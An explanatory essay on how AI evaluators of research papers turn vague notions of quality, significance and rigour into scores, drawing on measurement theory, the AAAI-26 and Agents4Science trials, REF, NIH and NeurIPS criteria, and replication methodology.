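# What an AI evaluator can mean by scientific quality, and why vague criteria weaken its scores

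## How an abstract idea becomes a score

An AI evaluator is a language model, working alone or with tools such as web search, that reads a research paper and returns a score, a written assessment or both. Conference organisers have turned to these systems because there are too many submissions for the available reviewers. Properties such as quality, rigour and importance are constructs, meaning that they are abstract and nobody can observe them directly. A reader can count a paper's experiments or check an equation, but has to infer rigour from observations like these. An AI evaluator has to do the same, so its score depends on which observations count as evidence and how much weight each one carries.

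### Two evaluators in use

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a large trial of AI reviewing for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the conference drew more than 30,000 submissions, about twice the previous year's number. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar a paper.

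The review system received only the submitted PDF from the authors. A text-recognition model converted the PDF into structured text, because in early tests the language model had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5, then OpenAI's most capable model, examined the paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code while checking the evaluations and the mathematics, and could search the web for related published work while judging significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft against the paper and revised it.

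The result was written in prose, with a synopsis, a summary, detailed strengths and weaknesses, and references, but no score. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) rules out scores, ratings and recommendations, and leaves subjective judgements to the human reviewers.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), they rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the widest gap, 0.67, on identifying technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more prone to dwell on minor issues, and the most frequent complaint in the written comments about the pilot was weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact. These are the impressions of volunteers who knew which reviews came from a machine. Biswas and colleagues also tested the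 system more directly. They planted one error in each of 783 altered copies of published papers and had another model judge whether the review named it. The full system caught 64 per cent of the errors, against 43 per cent for a single prompt. It did best on correctness (76 per cent) and worst on significance (45 per cent). The significance stage alone had caught 53 per cent, so the system lost some of its findings when it condensed its notes into one review.

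Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 with AI agents as the main authors, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each score 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). All three used the same prompt, with the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as the rubric. Only the 79 papers with an average of 4.0 or more went on to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48.

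### Four levels between the idea and the number

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method raises accuracy by two percentage points on each of three benchmarks (standard test sets), based on one run per benchmark. Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the model sees its examples, so a second run would give a somewhat different accuracy. With only one run per benchmark, nobody can tell whether two points is more than the normal variation between runs. Gains on all three benchmarks are some evidence that the method works. But if it had no effect, and each comparison were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, all three would still show gains one time in eight.

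In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) developed a framework for turning abstract concepts such as democracy into scores. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted it to the evaluation of generative AI, and it works just as well for scoring papers on qualities such as rigour. The framework has four levels, with a named step between each level and the next.

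The top level is the **background concept**, all the meanings that people attach to a word. For "rigour", these include sound statistics, honest reporting and careful reasoning.

*Systematisation* narrows that spread to a **systematised concept**, which is an explicit definition tied to observable things. For the single-run paper, the definition might be "the extent to which the reported experiments support the claim that the method raises accuracy". This is still too loose to score, so the designers also have to choose indicators, the observable features they will take as evidence, and say how the indicators combine. They might give the paper one point if its authors repeated each experiment, one if they reported the spread between runs, and one if they tuned the old method as carefully as the new one.

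*Operationalisation* turns the definition into an **instrument**, which is everything that produces the score. For an AI evaluator, the instrument includes the prompt, the scale, the model and the rule for adding up the score. A written description of how the instrument produces the score is an operational definition of rigour.

*Application* means using the instrument on actual papers to produce **measurements**. The single-run paper gets no points for repetition or spread. If its authors tuned both methods alike, it scores one out of three.

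The fourth step, *interrogation*, is to work back up from the measurements and check whether they and the instrument can be trusted. Here the levels help separate disputes about the definition from disputes about the instrument. For example, one statistician may object that the definition of rigour should also cover the choice of benchmarks. Another may accept the definition but find a fault in the instrument, because the model counted three benchmarks as three repetitions. Wallach and colleagues add that people without technical training can join disputes about the definition far more easily than disputes about the instrument, provided that somebody has written the definition down.

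*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes failures of validity as slippage between these levels. It also argues that a clear concept is not enough, because a measurement task has the form "measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population", and designers can leave any of the four terms vague. The AAAI team's trouble with equations illustrates vagueness about instances, since a bare PDF and a PDF with structured text gave the model two different things to judge, even though the paper was the same. Vagueness about the population matters too, because an instrument that works on machine-learning papers may fail on clinical trials, where "ran it once" means something else.

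### "Rate its quality from 1 to 10"

Suppose the designers of an evaluator give it the single-run paper with the instruction "Rate its quality from 1 to 10". The instruction is the instrument, and the number that the evaluator returns is the measurement. The designers have skipped systematisation, because they went from the background concept, the everyday idea of "quality", to the instrument without defining what "quality" means.

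The model will give a score even if quality is undefined. If it takes quality to mean how well the claims are supported, a 3 would be reasonable. If it takes quality to mean how useful the work would be if the gain is real, a 7 might be fair, and a well-written paper could earn a 9 for clarity. So a 7 may reflect one of these meanings, or a mixture in proportions that nobody chose or can recover from the number. Labels such as "1 = very poor, 10 = excellent" hardly help, since they use the same undefined idea.

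Wallach and colleagues find that this jump is common in machine learning. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. The developers gave crowdworkers only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalisation still counts. A language model told only to rate quality is in much the same position.

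The omission also makes the score hard to test. In an earlier version of the argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) repeat a warning from Adcock and Collier that checking validity against a concept with several competing meanings may give a different answer for each meaning. For example, a 7 for the single-run paper is probably too high if quality means support, but it may be too low if quality means clarity.

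The two conferences used more specific criteria. AAAI specified what to look for at each of its five stages, and the Agents4Science reviewers had guidelines and assessed soundness, significance, clarity and originality. But each of those four terms needs a definition too. Official bodies have written some, but their definitions differ.

### Why the procedure cannot be the definition

One option is to define quality as whatever the procedure returns. The American physicist P. W. Bridgman took roughly this view of scientific concepts in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his claim that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this account, length means only the act of laying down a measuring rod and counting. Einstein had shown that physicists had talked for centuries about distant events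 happening at the same time without any procedure for establishing it, and Bridgman wanted to spare physics another such surprise.

The problem is that each new procedure then defines a new concept. Bridgman accepted that a surveyor who measures a field with a tape and again with a beam of light has measured two different things. But then nobody can ask whether the beam gives the right length, or whether it improves on the tape. Agreement between the two results doesn't help either. *Operationism again*, a commentary on Bridgman, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. Without a concept that relates the two procedures, the match means nothing. Even the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had much sympathy with the programme, wrote in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* that Bridgman's formula "cannot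 be taken literally".

If quality were whatever an AI evaluator's prompt and model return, then changing one word of the prompt or upgrading the model would create a new kind of quality, and no prompt could measure quality badly. Anyone who thinks some prompts measure quality better than others has therefore rejected operationalism. An operational definition is still worth having as a record of what was done.

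Psychologists cannot measure anxiety or intelligence directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that such a construct gets its meaning from a theory about how it relates to other things. The researcher writes down those relations, derives predictions about the test scores and checks them. If a prediction fails, the researcher has to work out whether the fault lies in the test, the theory or the experiment. Several procedures can measure the same construct, and their agreement counts as evidence because the theory gave a reason to expect it. For example, if a paper's rigour means that its evidence supports its claims, findings from papers with high rigour scores should hold up more often when others repeat the work.

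Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence derived from this tradition and treat none as sufficient on its own. The table gives examples of how they apply to an AI score for rigour.

| Kind of validity evidence | What to check | Example for a rigour score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the definition, instrument and scores look reasonable | A statistician reads the prompt and notices that it omits repeated runs |
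| Content | Whether the definition covers the main parts of the idea, and whether the instrument follows the definition | An audit finds a bug that leaves one indicator out of the total |
| Convergent | Whether scores resemble those from validated instruments for the same or a similar concept | The scores track a careful audit by experts |
| Discriminant | Whether scores differ from measures of other concepts | The scores do not merely follow fluent prose |
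| Hypothesis | Whether scores confirm what people already know about the concept | A paper scores lower after someone removes its control experiment |
| Predictive | Whether scores predict related events outside the indicators | Results from high-scoring papers replicate more often |
| Consequential | What the act of measuring does to people and practice | Authors add cheap extra runs to collect points |

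In their account, content evidence has three parts: whether people disagree about what the concept means, whether the indicators capture it and nothing else, and whether the rule for combining them matches the theory. The single-run paper shows why the combining rule matters. The three-point rule above gives fair tuning as much credit as repetition, but a statistician could well argue that the tuning hardly matters without repetition.

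Most people first look for convergent evidence, usually by comparing AI scores with human ones. Such evidence requires a comparison measure that has already been validated, and human review scores do not meet that condition just because they come from humans.

### Consistent scores and correct scores

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel scorings of the same work agree. Validity is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation or use of the scores. The textbook chapter *Scale reliability and validity* gives the standard example of a bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds too low. The scale is perfectly reliable, but anyone who takes the reading as their weight is wrong. Similarly, an evaluator that gives the single-run paper a 7 on twenty occasions is consistent, but that doesn't establish whether the paper merits a 7, or for which quality.

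Scores can also contain random error. If twenty runs on the same paper gave scores ranging from 3 to 9, their average might still be about right. Some methodologists would call the procedure valid on average, while others wouldn't call anything so noisy valid. The dispute makes little difference to a decision based on one run, because a single score is of little use either way.

Tests of reliability differ from tests of validity. According to AAAI, the pilot team ran the system several times on the same inputs to see whether its output stayed consistent, which bears on reliability. The team also wrote special test papers to see whether the system could find mathematical or logical errors, which bears on validity.

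Two scorers show rank agreement when they put papers in a similar order, and level agreement when they give papers similar scores. Suppose that a human panel, an AI evaluator and a third scorer who makes very little effort each rate five papers from 1 to 10.

| Paper | Human panel | AI evaluator | Lazy scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| R | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| S | 6 | 8 | 5 |
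| T | 8 | 10 | 5 |

The panel and the AI evaluator rank the papers in the same order. Spearman's coefficient, a common measure of rank agreement, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of papers and d is the difference between a paper's two ranks. Every d here is zero, so the coefficient is 1, its maximum. But the two scorers differ by two points on every paper, so their mean absolute difference (the average gap, ignoring its sign) is 2. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, is also 1, because it is calculated from each scorer's deviations from their own average, and a constant gap cancels out.

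Whether the gap matters depends on how the scores are used. An organiser who wants the best two papers will pick S and T from either list, but with a pass mark of 6, the panel passes two papers and the AI evaluator passes four. The lazy scorer's scores are closer to the panel's than the AI evaluator's are, with a mean absolute difference of only 1.4, but they don't distinguish between papers. A report that gives only one of the two figures can make a poor evaluator look good.

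The models disagreed in both ways at Agents4Science. Bianchi and colleagues report an average Pearson correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models, low enough that two models could order many papers differently. Their score levels differed even more. With identical instructions and a six-point scale, GPT-5 averaged 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.23. The model therefore has to count as part of the instrument. The organisers had tuned the instructions on papers from an earlier conference to raise the correlation with human scores. A constant gap between scores does not affect correlation, so the tuning gave them no particular reason to expect the levels to match.

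On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, the mean absolute difference from the human score was 0.91 for GPT-5, 1.09 for Claude and 2.73 for Gemini. The models had scored these papers highest, so the figures may not hold for the rest, and selecting papers this way probably widens the gap for a model that tends to give high scores. Gemini's higher scores mattered because the organisers used a fixed cut-off of 4.0 to decide which papers went to a human expert. If they had applied it to a single model's scores, a paper with that model's average score would have passed with Gemini but fallen 1.7 points short with GPT-5.

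## What people mean by research quality

Designers of an AI evaluator can draw on a good deal of existing work to define quality. Sociologists have asked researchers what they admire in each other's work, and funders and conferences have written criteria for their reviewers. Most of the resulting lists have similar headings, but the content under each heading differs.

### Originality, plausibility and value

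Langfeldt, Nedeva and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature in *Co-existing Notions of Research Quality* and found three recurring attributes: originality, plausibility (or reliability) and value (or usefulness). The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had given nearly the same list in 1962. For Polanyi, a paper was plausible if it was free of fraud and its conclusions did not look unsound in light of current knowledge. Its originality depended on how unexpected the discovery was. Its scientific value depended on its accuracy, importance for the wider system of knowledge and the interest of its subject. A year later the physicist Alvin Weinberg added technological and social merit, because he wanted a way to set priorities between whole fields.

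Later studies found criteria similar to Polanyi's. Senior researchers in ten fields told the Norwegian researcher Magnus Gulbrandsen that they valued solidity, originality, relevance to science and relevance to society. The sociologist Michèle Lamont found that reviewers judged grant applications on criteria including methods, significance and originality. These findings aren't quite independent, since the later researchers probably knew the earlier lists, and Langfeldt co-wrote a report on the Norwegian interviews. Still, nobody seems to have found a field where researchers are indifferent to all three of Polanyi's criteria.

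Fields differ in what they mean by originality, plausibility and value. A paper can be original in its topic, theory, data, method or result, and fields differ on whether they welcome radical originality. Standards for plausibility vary more. Researchers in experimental fields want results that others can replicate, while engineers sometimes accept successful use in industry as a sign of reliable work. Economists look for well-specified, testable models, and scholars in the humanities look for thorough argument. Value may mean progress within a field or benefit outside it, and engineers and clinical researchers tend to give more weight to outside benefit.

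Suppose a paper describes a sensor that detects cracks in bridges. Three railway companies already use it, but its inventors never repeated their laboratory measurements. An engineer might reasonably call the work reliable, while a physicist might reasonably disagree. The designers of an evaluator have to choose which standard it applies.

### Who sets the standard

Langfeldt and colleagues also distinguish ideas of quality by where they come from. Field-type notions come from specialists, who judge a paper by what it adds to their body of knowledge and enforce their standards mainly through peer review. Space-type notions (the "space" is the world of research policy and funding) come from administrators, funders and others who know research well but don't specialize in the field. These people often expect their notions to hold across all fields, and they care about things outside any field's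 own knowledge, such as economic benefit. They are also more likely to rely on proxies, such as the reputation of a paper's journal.

In this scheme, researchers from a neighbouring field can also count as knowledgeable lay people, so a review by scientists does not necessarily apply a field's own standards. An AI evaluator that applies one prompt to every subject is arguably in the same position as these researchers, even if specialists wrote the prompt.

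Langfeldt and Steffy (2025), in *The plurality and contexts of research quality notions*, used a large survey to compare how researchers in different disciplines and working conditions characterise the research they value most. Disciplines shared some notions of quality and differed on others, but discipline accounted for only part of the variation. Answers also varied with the type of organisation, how much researchers dealt with clients and practitioners, and how far they relied on outside infrastructure and multidisciplinary work. For example, people at research institutes were more likely than people at universities to name societal impact as a mark of the best research.

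One rubric per discipline may therefore not be enough, because two economists with different employers may want different things from a paper. The survey doesn't establish that the employer causes the difference, since people who care about societal impact may simply choose to work at institutes. It also asked about the best research, whereas most papers an evaluator scores are ordinary. The qualities people admire in a classic may not be the ones they use to tell a decent paper from a weak one.

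### Three official definitions

The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national assessment of university research, which the funding bodies use to distribute around £2 billion a year. Expert panels give each research output, mostly papers and books, a single grade for originality, significance and rigour. REF 2014 defined the top grade, four star, as "world-leading" on these three criteria, and that wording is still used. The University of Sussex's *REF 2021 assessment criteria and level definitions* lists three star as "internationally excellent" but short of the highest standards, two star as "recognised internationally" and one star as "recognised nationally".

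The REF uses these phrases for levels of quality, although they sound like descriptions of fame or geography, so a history of one Welsh parish can be world-leading. A language model that took the words literally might look for foreign co-authors or citations from abroad, and reward something the REF does not intend to count.

REF 2021 defined originality as the extent to which an output makes an important and innovative contribution to knowledge in its field. Significance was the output's actual or potential influence on scholarly thought, or on policy and practice. Rigour was intellectual coherence and integrity, together with robust and appropriate methods, sources and concepts. The main panels, each covering a group of disciplines, added their own characteristics. For medicine and the life sciences, Edinburgh Napier University's *Main Panel A supplementary criteria*, from an earlier REF,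 includes design, method, execution and analysis, but also "the scale, challenge and logistical difficulty posed by the research". A large drug trial could therefore earn some credit for being hard to run. The physical scientists and engineers put more weight on influence. The university's *Main Panel B supplementary criteria* describes one-star work as "useful but unlikely to have more than a minor influence in the field". For arts and humanities, its *Main Panel D supplementary criteria* describes two-star work as "a recognised point of reference" and "of some influence".

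Universities have to turn this into criteria their staff can apply when choosing what to submit. Aberystwyth University's *REF Research Output Quality Criteria* is a table with a row for originality, where four star means "outstandingly novel" and three star "significantly novel". The table doesn't define the difference between the two. The next row, on agenda-setting research, is headed "Originality and/or Significance", apparently because whoever drew up the table couldn't assign agenda-setting to one criterion or the other.

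For the next exercise, REF 2029 (2026) published final panel criteria on 11 November 2026 and announced that all four main panels had agreed shared criteria and quality definitions for the first time. The level definitions are in an annex to REF 2029's *Panel criteria and working methods*. Universities have until November 2028 to submit, so no panel has yet graded anything under the new text, and existing REF grades still rest on the older definitions. Shared wording should make a three-star chemistry paper easier to compare with a three-star play, but it might also fit both less well, which is the usual drawback of a space-type notion.

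The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, changed its review criteria for most research grant applications due on or after 25 January 2025. Reviewers now consider three factors. The first is the importance of the research, which combines significance and innovation, and the second is rigour and feasibility. Reviewers score each of these from 1 (best) to 9. They do not score the third factor, expertise and resources, and only say whether the team has what the project requires. They also give an overall impact score for how likely the project is to have a strong and lasting influence on its field.

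On the 2025 NeurIPS form, reviewers rated each paper from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, then gave it an overall score from 1 to 6. The table compares the three schemes.

| | REF 2021 | NIH, from January 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | Finished research outputs | Proposals for research | Submitted papers |
| "Quality" | Originality, significance and rigour together | "Scientific quality" means rigour and feasibility | Technical soundness, one of four ratings |
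| "Significance" | Actual or potential influence on scholarship, policy or practice | Importance of the problem, and strength of the earlier work behind the project | Usefulness to others, including better results on a difficult task |
| Newness | A criterion of its own, "originality" | "Innovation", which counts towards importance | A rating of its own, "originality", which new insight into old methods can satisfy |
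| Rigour | Coherence, integrity and suitable methods | Likelihood of unbiased, reproducible results | Support for the claims, rated under "quality" |
| Writing | No separate criterion | No separate criterion | A rating of its own, "clarity" |
| Best grade | Four star | 1 | 6 |

The REF uses the word "quality" to cover everything about the work, while the NIH and NeurIPS use it only for the technical side. A paper with flawless experiments on a trivial question would rate high for quality on the NeurIPS form but could get a poor grade from the REF.

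The meaning of "significance" also varies. A REF panel may count influence on policy, while NeurIPS reviewers mostly consider whether other researchers and practitioners will use the work. At the NIH, significance also covers the rigour of the earlier studies that justify the project, so a reviewer can mark down a proposal's significance because somebody else's experiments were weak. The REF also uses the word elsewhere in the same exercise. According to the University of York's *REF 2029 condensed guidance*, panels judge impact case studies, which describe effects on the world beyond academia, by their "reach and significance".

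The frameworks differ most in how they treat newness. NIH reviewers value innovation for what it adds to a project's importance, and under their guidance a project without new concepts may still be critical for its field. The REF requires newness before grading starts, because REF 2029 (2025) defines research as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared". It then credits newness again under the originality criterion, whose 2021 definition includes the word "important", which one would expect under significance.

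Suppose a team carefully repeats a famous psychology experiment with ten times as many participants and finds no effect. How well this replication scores depends on the criteria. In the everyday sense, it has almost no originality, because it was designed to copy earlier work. Under the REF definition it could do fairly well, because new empirical findings count. A NeurIPS reviewer could credit it for new insight into an existing method, if the subject suited the conference. NIH reviewers assessing it as a proposal could call it highly important without requiring it to be novel.

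### Why a shared list does not settle disagreements

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, gave reasons to think that competent judges would still disagree even if every funder and conference agreed on the same list of criteria and definitions, and that neither side would have to be wrong. His 1977 essay "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" discusses five qualities that scientists generally want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning that the theory leads to new discoveries.

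Kuhn's first point was that each of these criteria is imprecise. Simplicity, for example, could be judged in different ways when sixteenth-century astronomers chose between Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the sun there. Calculating where a planet would be next month took about the same amount of work in both. But to explain the broad pattern, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Astronomers who chose different systems could both say they had chosen the simpler one.

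The second point was that the qualities conflict. Copernicus was simpler in the second sense, but Ptolemy was more consistent with the physics of the day, which explained falling stones by their tendency to move towards a central earth. Accuracy didn't break the tie, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler rebuilt it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. An astronomer had to decide how much simplicity was worth how much consistency, and no rule that everyone accepted gave the answer. (The problem has a formal relative in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining rankings.)

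Kuhn concluded that the five qualities work as values that influence a scientist's choice of theory without determining it. He thought science benefits from this, because if all scientists weighed the values identically, they would all move to a new theory at once or all stay with the old one, leaving nobody to develop the alternative.

Kuhn was writing about theories, and most papers don't propose one, but his argument applies to them too. Two reviewers of a bold new method tested in a single run can agree that it is very original and not very rigorous, and still disagree about whether to accept it. Kuhn's last point may matter most for AI evaluators. Several thousand human reviewers weigh originality against rigour in many different ways, so an unusual paper has some chance of reaching a sympathetic reader. One model with one prompt probably weighs them much more uniformly across papers.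 Authors who want equal treatment may like that, but if Kuhn was right, some of the disagreement it removes was useful.

### One property, several properties or a verdict

These disputes partly come from different ideas about what kind of thing quality is.

One idea is that good papers share an underlying property, and that the criteria reflect its effects. The best argument for this is that a team's competence and care affect every part of its work. A team that repeats its runs probably also reads the literature properly, picks a question worth answering and admits what went wrong, so its paper should do well on every criterion. The psychologist Charles Spearman argued similarly about intelligence in 1904. Pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed a general ability as the common cause. If quality works this way, it is sensible to ask for a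 single score, and leaving out one criterion does little harm because the others carry much of the same information. The weak point is that competence and care belong to the team, and very good teams also publish minor papers.

One view is that quality is a bundle of separate properties, such as rigor and originality. A paper can have one without the other, and people can change one without changing the rest. The replication above is rigorous but, in the ordinary sense, unoriginal, while a daring conjecture with little support is original but not rigorous. Repeating the single-run paper's experiment twenty times would improve the evidence for its claim without making the idea any more or less original. Similarly, flats vary in size, light, location and price, and nobody supposes that a hidden "flat quality" produces all four. A buyer who wants a single score has to decide how much each property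 matters. A paper's properties interact more than a flat's, since a new and important result is worth very little if it is false. Simply adding the scores would miss this interaction, but the bundle view can account for it with a better rule for combining them.

The third idea is that quality is the verdict of a competent community. In the crude version, a paper is good if its reviewers happened to like it, which is a form of operationalism that uses reviewers' verdicts as the measurement. In the serious version, we can learn a paper's quality only through the judgement of people who understand the field, and those people also made the standards, so it is hard to see how a field as a whole could be wrong when it applies them. National assessment works rather like this in practice. REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025) describes the exercise as "a process of expert review" and allows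 no appeal against the results. Langfeldt and colleagues propose that researchers study how communities come to recognise quality instead of asking what it is, though they don't argue that a verdict creates quality.

The obvious objection is that communities change their minds. Hardly anyone noticed Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity until 1900, and it seems odd to say that the paper became good that year. A defender can reply that quality depends on the verdict a community would reach with all the evidence and enough time. That is a reasonable reply, but nobody has that verdict when a conference has to decide next month. It also makes the scores from three busy reviewers only evidence about quality, as they were on the other two views.

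The choice between these views determines what a comparison with human scores can establish. Suppose an AI evaluator finds an error in a proof that the human panel missed, and so gives a low score to a paper the panel liked. On the crude verdict view, the evaluator is wrong, since its job was to predict the panel. On the other views, including the serious verdict view, the evaluator may well be right and the panel wrong. Developers who report agreement with human reviewers as though it were accuracy have adopted the crude view, perhaps without noticing.

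The bundle view seems to fit the official definitions best, because they all list criteria that a paper can satisfy separately. The REF and NIH also ask for a single judgement at the end, but they need one to make a decision, so it isn't evidence that quality is a single property.

### Does quality cause its indicators or consist of them?

Statisticians have two models that correspond to the first two views, and they make different predictions. In a **reflective model**, the construct causes the indicators:

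x_i = λ_i η + ε_i

Here η (eta) is the construct, a paper's quality. Each x_i is an indicator, such as a score for originality or soundness. The loading λ_i measures how strongly quality affects that indicator, and the error term ε_i covers everything else that affects it. A patient's temperature reading and shivering fit this pattern because the infection causes both.

A **formative model** runs the other way:

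η = Σ γ_i x_i + ζ

Now the indicators make up the construct. Each weight γ_i measures how much an indicator contributes, and ζ (zeta) covers any part of quality that the listed indicators leave out. The textbook example is socio-economic status, which social scientists build from income, education and occupation. Losing a well-paid job lowers a person's status, but the lower status doesn't change their education.

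Only the reflective model predicts that indicators correlate. To see why, take two indicators, x_1 and x_2, and assume that their errors are unrelated to quality and to each other. The only thing they have in common is then η, and their covariance (the extent to which they vary together) is

Cov(x_1, x_2) = λ_1 λ_2 Var(η)

If quality and the indicators all have a variance of 1, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. With loadings of, say, 0.8 for soundness, 0.7 for originality and 0.6 for significance, soundness and originality should correlate at 0.56, soundness and significance at 0.48, and originality and significance at 0.42. If a large and varied set of papers showed correlations near zero instead, a model with one common cause and loadings like these would be wrong.

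The formative equation defines η from the indicators without predicting how they correlate. Originality and rigour could correlate at 0.5, zero or −0.5, and the designers would calculate quality in the same way.

If originality scores hardly correlate with the rest of a rubric, the right response therefore depends on the model. On the reflective model, originality is a poor indicator of quality, and the designers might drop it with little loss of precision. On the formative model, dropping it would change what the score means, and originality is especially worth keeping because no other item carries the same information. Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic that rises as the items on a scale correlate more strongly, is a sensible check for a reflective scale but can be badly misleading for a formative one.

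High correlations between criteria are weaker evidence of a common quality than this suggests, because they can arise without one. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that when army officers rated their men, the scores for intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too closely related to be believable. A good general impression had apparently raised all of them, an effect he called a halo. In the equations, a halo makes the errors correlate, so the covariance becomes λ_1 λ_2 Var(η) + Cov(ε_1, ε_2), and the second term can be large even if the loadings are zero. An AI evaluator that scores every criterion in one pass over a paper may well have the same problem. Scoring each criterion in a separate run would help a little, but the same fluent introduction could still influence every score.

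Selection can push correlations the other way. Suppose half the papers submitted to a conference are original, half are rigorous, and the two traits are independent. If the conference rejects the papers with neither, a third of the accepted papers have both strengths, a third are only original and a third are only rigorous. The correlation between originality and rigour is zero among the submissions but −0.5 among the accepted papers. So a test of the one-property view that uses only published papers is biased against that view.

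The same checklist can be both reflective and formative, depending on what it is used to measure. In the three-point rigour score for the single-run paper, an author's general carefulness might cause the repeated runs, the reported spread and the fair tuning, so the checklist is reflective as a measure of carefulness. As a measure of how well the evidence supports the claim, it is at least partly formative, because repeated runs strengthen the evidence however careful the author is. This distinction matters when authors know about the checklist, because a careless author can add twenty honest runs just to gain a point, which improves the paper's evidence without making the author more careful.

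A formative model is therefore probably the more natural choice for overall quality, but its designers could not calculate the weights from originality, rigour and significance scores, even for a million papers, because η is not in the data. They can fit the weights to an outside result such as acceptance or later citations, but the weights then describe what predicts that result. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how much to weight originality against rigour and significance.

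## Turning rigour into checks

Rigour seems the easiest of these criteria to automate, because much of the evidence for it is in a paper's code, data and records. Designers of AI evaluators have borrowed most of their indicators of rigour from the reformers who responded to the "replication crisis", in which researchers, especially in psychology, often failed to get the same results when they repeated published experiments. Five indicators recur, each of which is evidence of something narrower than rigour: computational reproducibility, replication on new data, robustness to analysis choices, preregistration, and traceability of claims to evidence.

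### Computational reproducibility

To check computational reproducibility, an evaluator rebuilds the authors' software environment, runs their code on their data and compares the output with the numbers in the paper. A match is evidence that the numbers came from this code and that the authors copied them correctly.

The evaluator still has to decide which numbers to check and which code produces them. The agent in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) treats each experimental table and figure in the main body of a paper as a result to check. It uses the authors' declarations to find the relevant code and plan a feasible run. Authors can respond to a reported problem by correcting the code or explaining what the agent misunderstood. They need that chance because a failed run may only mean that the agent installed the wrong version of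 a package.

Suppose the single-run paper's code fixes the random seed, the number that determines every chance event in training. An evaluator that runs the code gets the same two-point gain on all three benchmarks, and the paper passes. But the evaluator has only repeated the same run with the same seed, so the gain could still be due to chance. The check would also miss a bug in the code, because the bug would be present in both runs.

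### Replication on new data

Replication means collecting new data in the same way and seeing whether a similar result appears. Success is evidence that the original result was not a fluke of one sample.

An evaluator can check the single-run paper's result by repeating the training with new seeds, because each run is a new draw from the same process. Suppose the evaluator trains the old and new methods ten times each on one benchmark, and the ten gains average 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average is 1.5/√10, or about 0.47, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.5. The interval includes zero, so the new method may not improve performance at all. With this much variation, a two-point gain in a single run would not be unusual. The paper needed this check, which takes twenty training runs per benchmark.

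Even if all ten new runs gain about two points, the new method may not work. If some test questions had leaked into its training data, the gain would recur with every seed. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) lists such leakage, along with poorly tuned baselines, among the ways a false result can replicate.

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, showed with a simulation how far this can go. They generated data in which an outcome rose by 20 units for each unit of a predictor, but the simulated researchers had only noisy measurements of the predictor and fitted an ordinary straight line that ignored the noise. Noise of this kind flattens the line. In large samples,

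fitted slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + N)

where V is the real variance of the predictor and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, a true slope of 20 comes out at about 10, however many teams repeat the study. In one simulated dataset of 100 points, the faulty analysis gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7.94 to 12.37, while the correct model gave 19.86 to 20.21.

Devezer and colleagues then varied the amount of noise and calculated how often replications would return the same wrong slope. For each wrong slope, they found a level of noise at which almost every replication returned it. When the noise in the predictor was ten times as variable as the ordinary sampling error, almost every replication showed no effect, although the true effect was large. Larger samples made this worse by narrowing the intervals around the wrong value. A researcher who adjusted her design to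 raise the replication rate could bring it close to 100 per cent while her estimate stayed 13 units from the true value.

They also proved the converse, that a true result can have a replication rate close to zero, for instance when the effect is small compared with the sampling error. The two proofs refute the rule that whatever replicates is true and whatever doesn't is false, but they don't establish how often replication misleads in practice, which depends on how common such faults are in a field.

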